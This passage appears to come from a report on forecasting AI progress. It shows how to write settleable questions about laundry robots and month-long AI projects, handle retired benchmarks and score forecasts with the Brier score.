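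One question about household robots that could be settled is "By December 31, 2028, will one model of robot do a load of laundry acceptably in at least 45 of 50 unfamiliar homes?" The claim that AI will soon handle month-long remote projects could be rewritten as "By December 31, 2028, will one AI system complete at least 10 of 20 month-long projects to the client's satisfaction?" Both questions need written resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the forecast came true.

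| | Laundry | Month-long project |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Take clothes from a basket, wash, dry and fold them, and put them away | Take a project from the first brief to the final files, where professionals estimate 140 to 180 hours of work |
| Conditions | Homes drawn at random from volunteers and new to the developer; a ten-minute briefing; no remote control or physical help | Projects from 20 clients in at least five fields; the client answers questions and changes one requirement halfway; no human help for the AI |
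| Quality standard | The resident would accept the result from a paid cleaner, and nothing is damaged | The client would pay the agreed price after at most two rounds of revision |
| Time limit | Two hours, not counting time when the machines are running | 30 calendar days |
| Cost limit | $40 per load, including the robot, computing and supervision | The fee of a professional who does the same project |
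| Number of trials | One load in each of 50 homes | One attempt at each of 20 projects |
| Judges | Three people independent of the maker, using uncut video and the resident's verdict | The client and two professionals, who don't know which result came from the AI |
| Publication deadline | March 31, 2029 | March 31, 2029 |

The laundry task builds on Second Thoughts, which proposes a robot that walks into a random house and gets only the help a house-sitter would need. The table adds a limit or a test for reliability, speed, cost and transfer, which Epoch AI uses to assess robots.

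The threshold of 45 homes corresponds to a 90% success rate, but chance also affects whether a robot passes. A robot with a true success rate of 80% would pass about 5% of the time, one with 90% about 62% of the time, and one with 95% about 96% of the time. The forecaster is predicting whether a robot will pass this test, which is slightly different from predicting whether its true success rate is above 90%.

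The project question requires paying a professional to do the same work as the AI. At $50 an hour and 160 hours per project, this costs $160,000 for all 20 projects. The professional's work provides a human baseline, and the judges can compare the two results without knowing who made them. Each client should get a sheet of facts in advance and answer questions only from it. That way, an AI that asks good questions learns more than one that doesn't, but neither the AI nor the professional benefits from having a talkative client.

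The clients should also choose their projects before the AI systems in the test exist. Second Thoughts points out that if AI can do a type of freelance job, clients will stop posting it, so the share of posted jobs that AI can do might stay near zero however good AI becomes. Projects chosen in early 2027 would still include work that clients may have stopped hiring people to do by late 2028.

A robot test may be so expensive that nobody is willing to run it. If the question then resolves to "no" by default, a forecast of 10% could mean that the robot will probably fail or that nobody will pay for the test. It is better to find a sponsor in advance. If there is no sponsor, question writers can ask how likely the robot is to pass if someone runs the test, and leave the forecasts unscored if nobody does.

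### How wording changes the answer

Small changes to the laundry question would greatly change the right forecast. Suppose a robot succeeds 52% of the time, about the average that Physical Intelligence achieved on the household tasks in Holson's challenge. It would almost certainly pass if the question required one success in 50 homes, but would have practically no chance if it required 45. Removing the cost limit would also make "yes" much more likely, because a robot may fold laundry well long before it does so for $40.

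Respondents and readers can also misunderstand a question. In 2025, LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of panelists is different from a probability. If every expert were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" would be 23% even though every expert was certain that most of the panel would not choose it. The institute corrected its report and post, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

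A summary can distort a forecast even when the question is sound. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that a blog post about another LEAP survey lost the nuance of the full report. Anyone who cites a forecast should therefore quote the original question along with the number.

A single date also doesn't show why forecasters disagree. Epoch AI notes that two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still have very different timelines, because one thinks the scores mean less for real work. Asking each forecaster to predict next year's Remote Labor Index score and the share of freelance spending that goes to AI would show whether they disagree about the scores or about what the scores mean for real work.

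### When the benchmark changes before the date

Question writers often rely on an existing benchmark because it saves them from organising a test, but their questions then depend on the benchmark owner's decisions. The AI Digest survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI removed the whole category in April, so the question could not be settled. Robocurve's retirement of its robot benchmark would cause the same problem for questions that rely on it.

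LEAP's question about AI-assisted work hours has a fallback. It uses a future edition of a study by the St. Louis Fed, or a similar study chosen by an expert panel that the institute appoints. This keeps the question alive, at the price of some discretion. For a benchmark, the rules could set out this order:

1. Use the owner's official result for the version named in the question.
2. If there is none, accept a rerun of the same tasks by an independent tester.
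3. If the tasks are no longer available, use a successor benchmark, but only if at least one model has scores on both versions, so that a named judge can convert the threshold.
4. Otherwise, leave the question unscored.

The last rule should not apply if the best system had already passed the threshold. In that case the answer should be "yes" whatever happens to the benchmark afterwards. Owners often retire a benchmark because systems have nearly mastered it, so leaving every question about a retired benchmark unscored would remove the cases of fastest progress from the record.

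Question writers should decide at the start whether the scaffold can change. A question about what customers could achieve can allow "any scaffold, with a budget of up to $150 per project", while a question about how much the models have improved should use a fixed scaffold. If the owner upgrades the fixed scaffold, someone should run an older model in both versions and adjust the threshold by the difference between its two scores in log-odds.

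The rules also have to specify whose report of the score counts and when the score becomes final. When Claude Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index fell from 16.1% to 15.8%, the answer to a question about reaching 16% would have changed from "yes" to "no". If a question accepts only the official leaderboard, the 41.3% that Anthropic reported would not count until the leaderboard listed it.

### Scoring the forecasts

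The most common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.21. If they say 10% to sound confident, their expected score is 0.25, which is worse.

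In the AI Digest survey, for example, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity in 2025, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened.

| Risk area | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
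| Weapons | 30% | Yes | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.26 |

The median respondent did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% every time, despite being on the right side of 50% twice. This average excludes the persuasion question, with a forecast of 40%, because OpenAI dropped the category and the question had no fallback rule for that case. A rule counting a dropped category as "no" would have given the forecast a score of 0.16 and lowered the average to 0.23, slightly better than always answering 50%.

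Three or four questions are far too few to tell skill from luck. A forecaster can build a longer record by giving probabilities for several thresholds and dates, such as scores of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on the Remote Labor Index in June and December 2027. Unlike a single predicted score, these eight forecasts also show how uncertain the forecaster is. But one strong model could settle most of them at once, so they are weaker evidence of skill than eight forecasts on unrelated subjects. Comparing the forecaster's average accuracy with that of a simple log-odds trend on the same questions would show whether the forecaster's judgment added anything.
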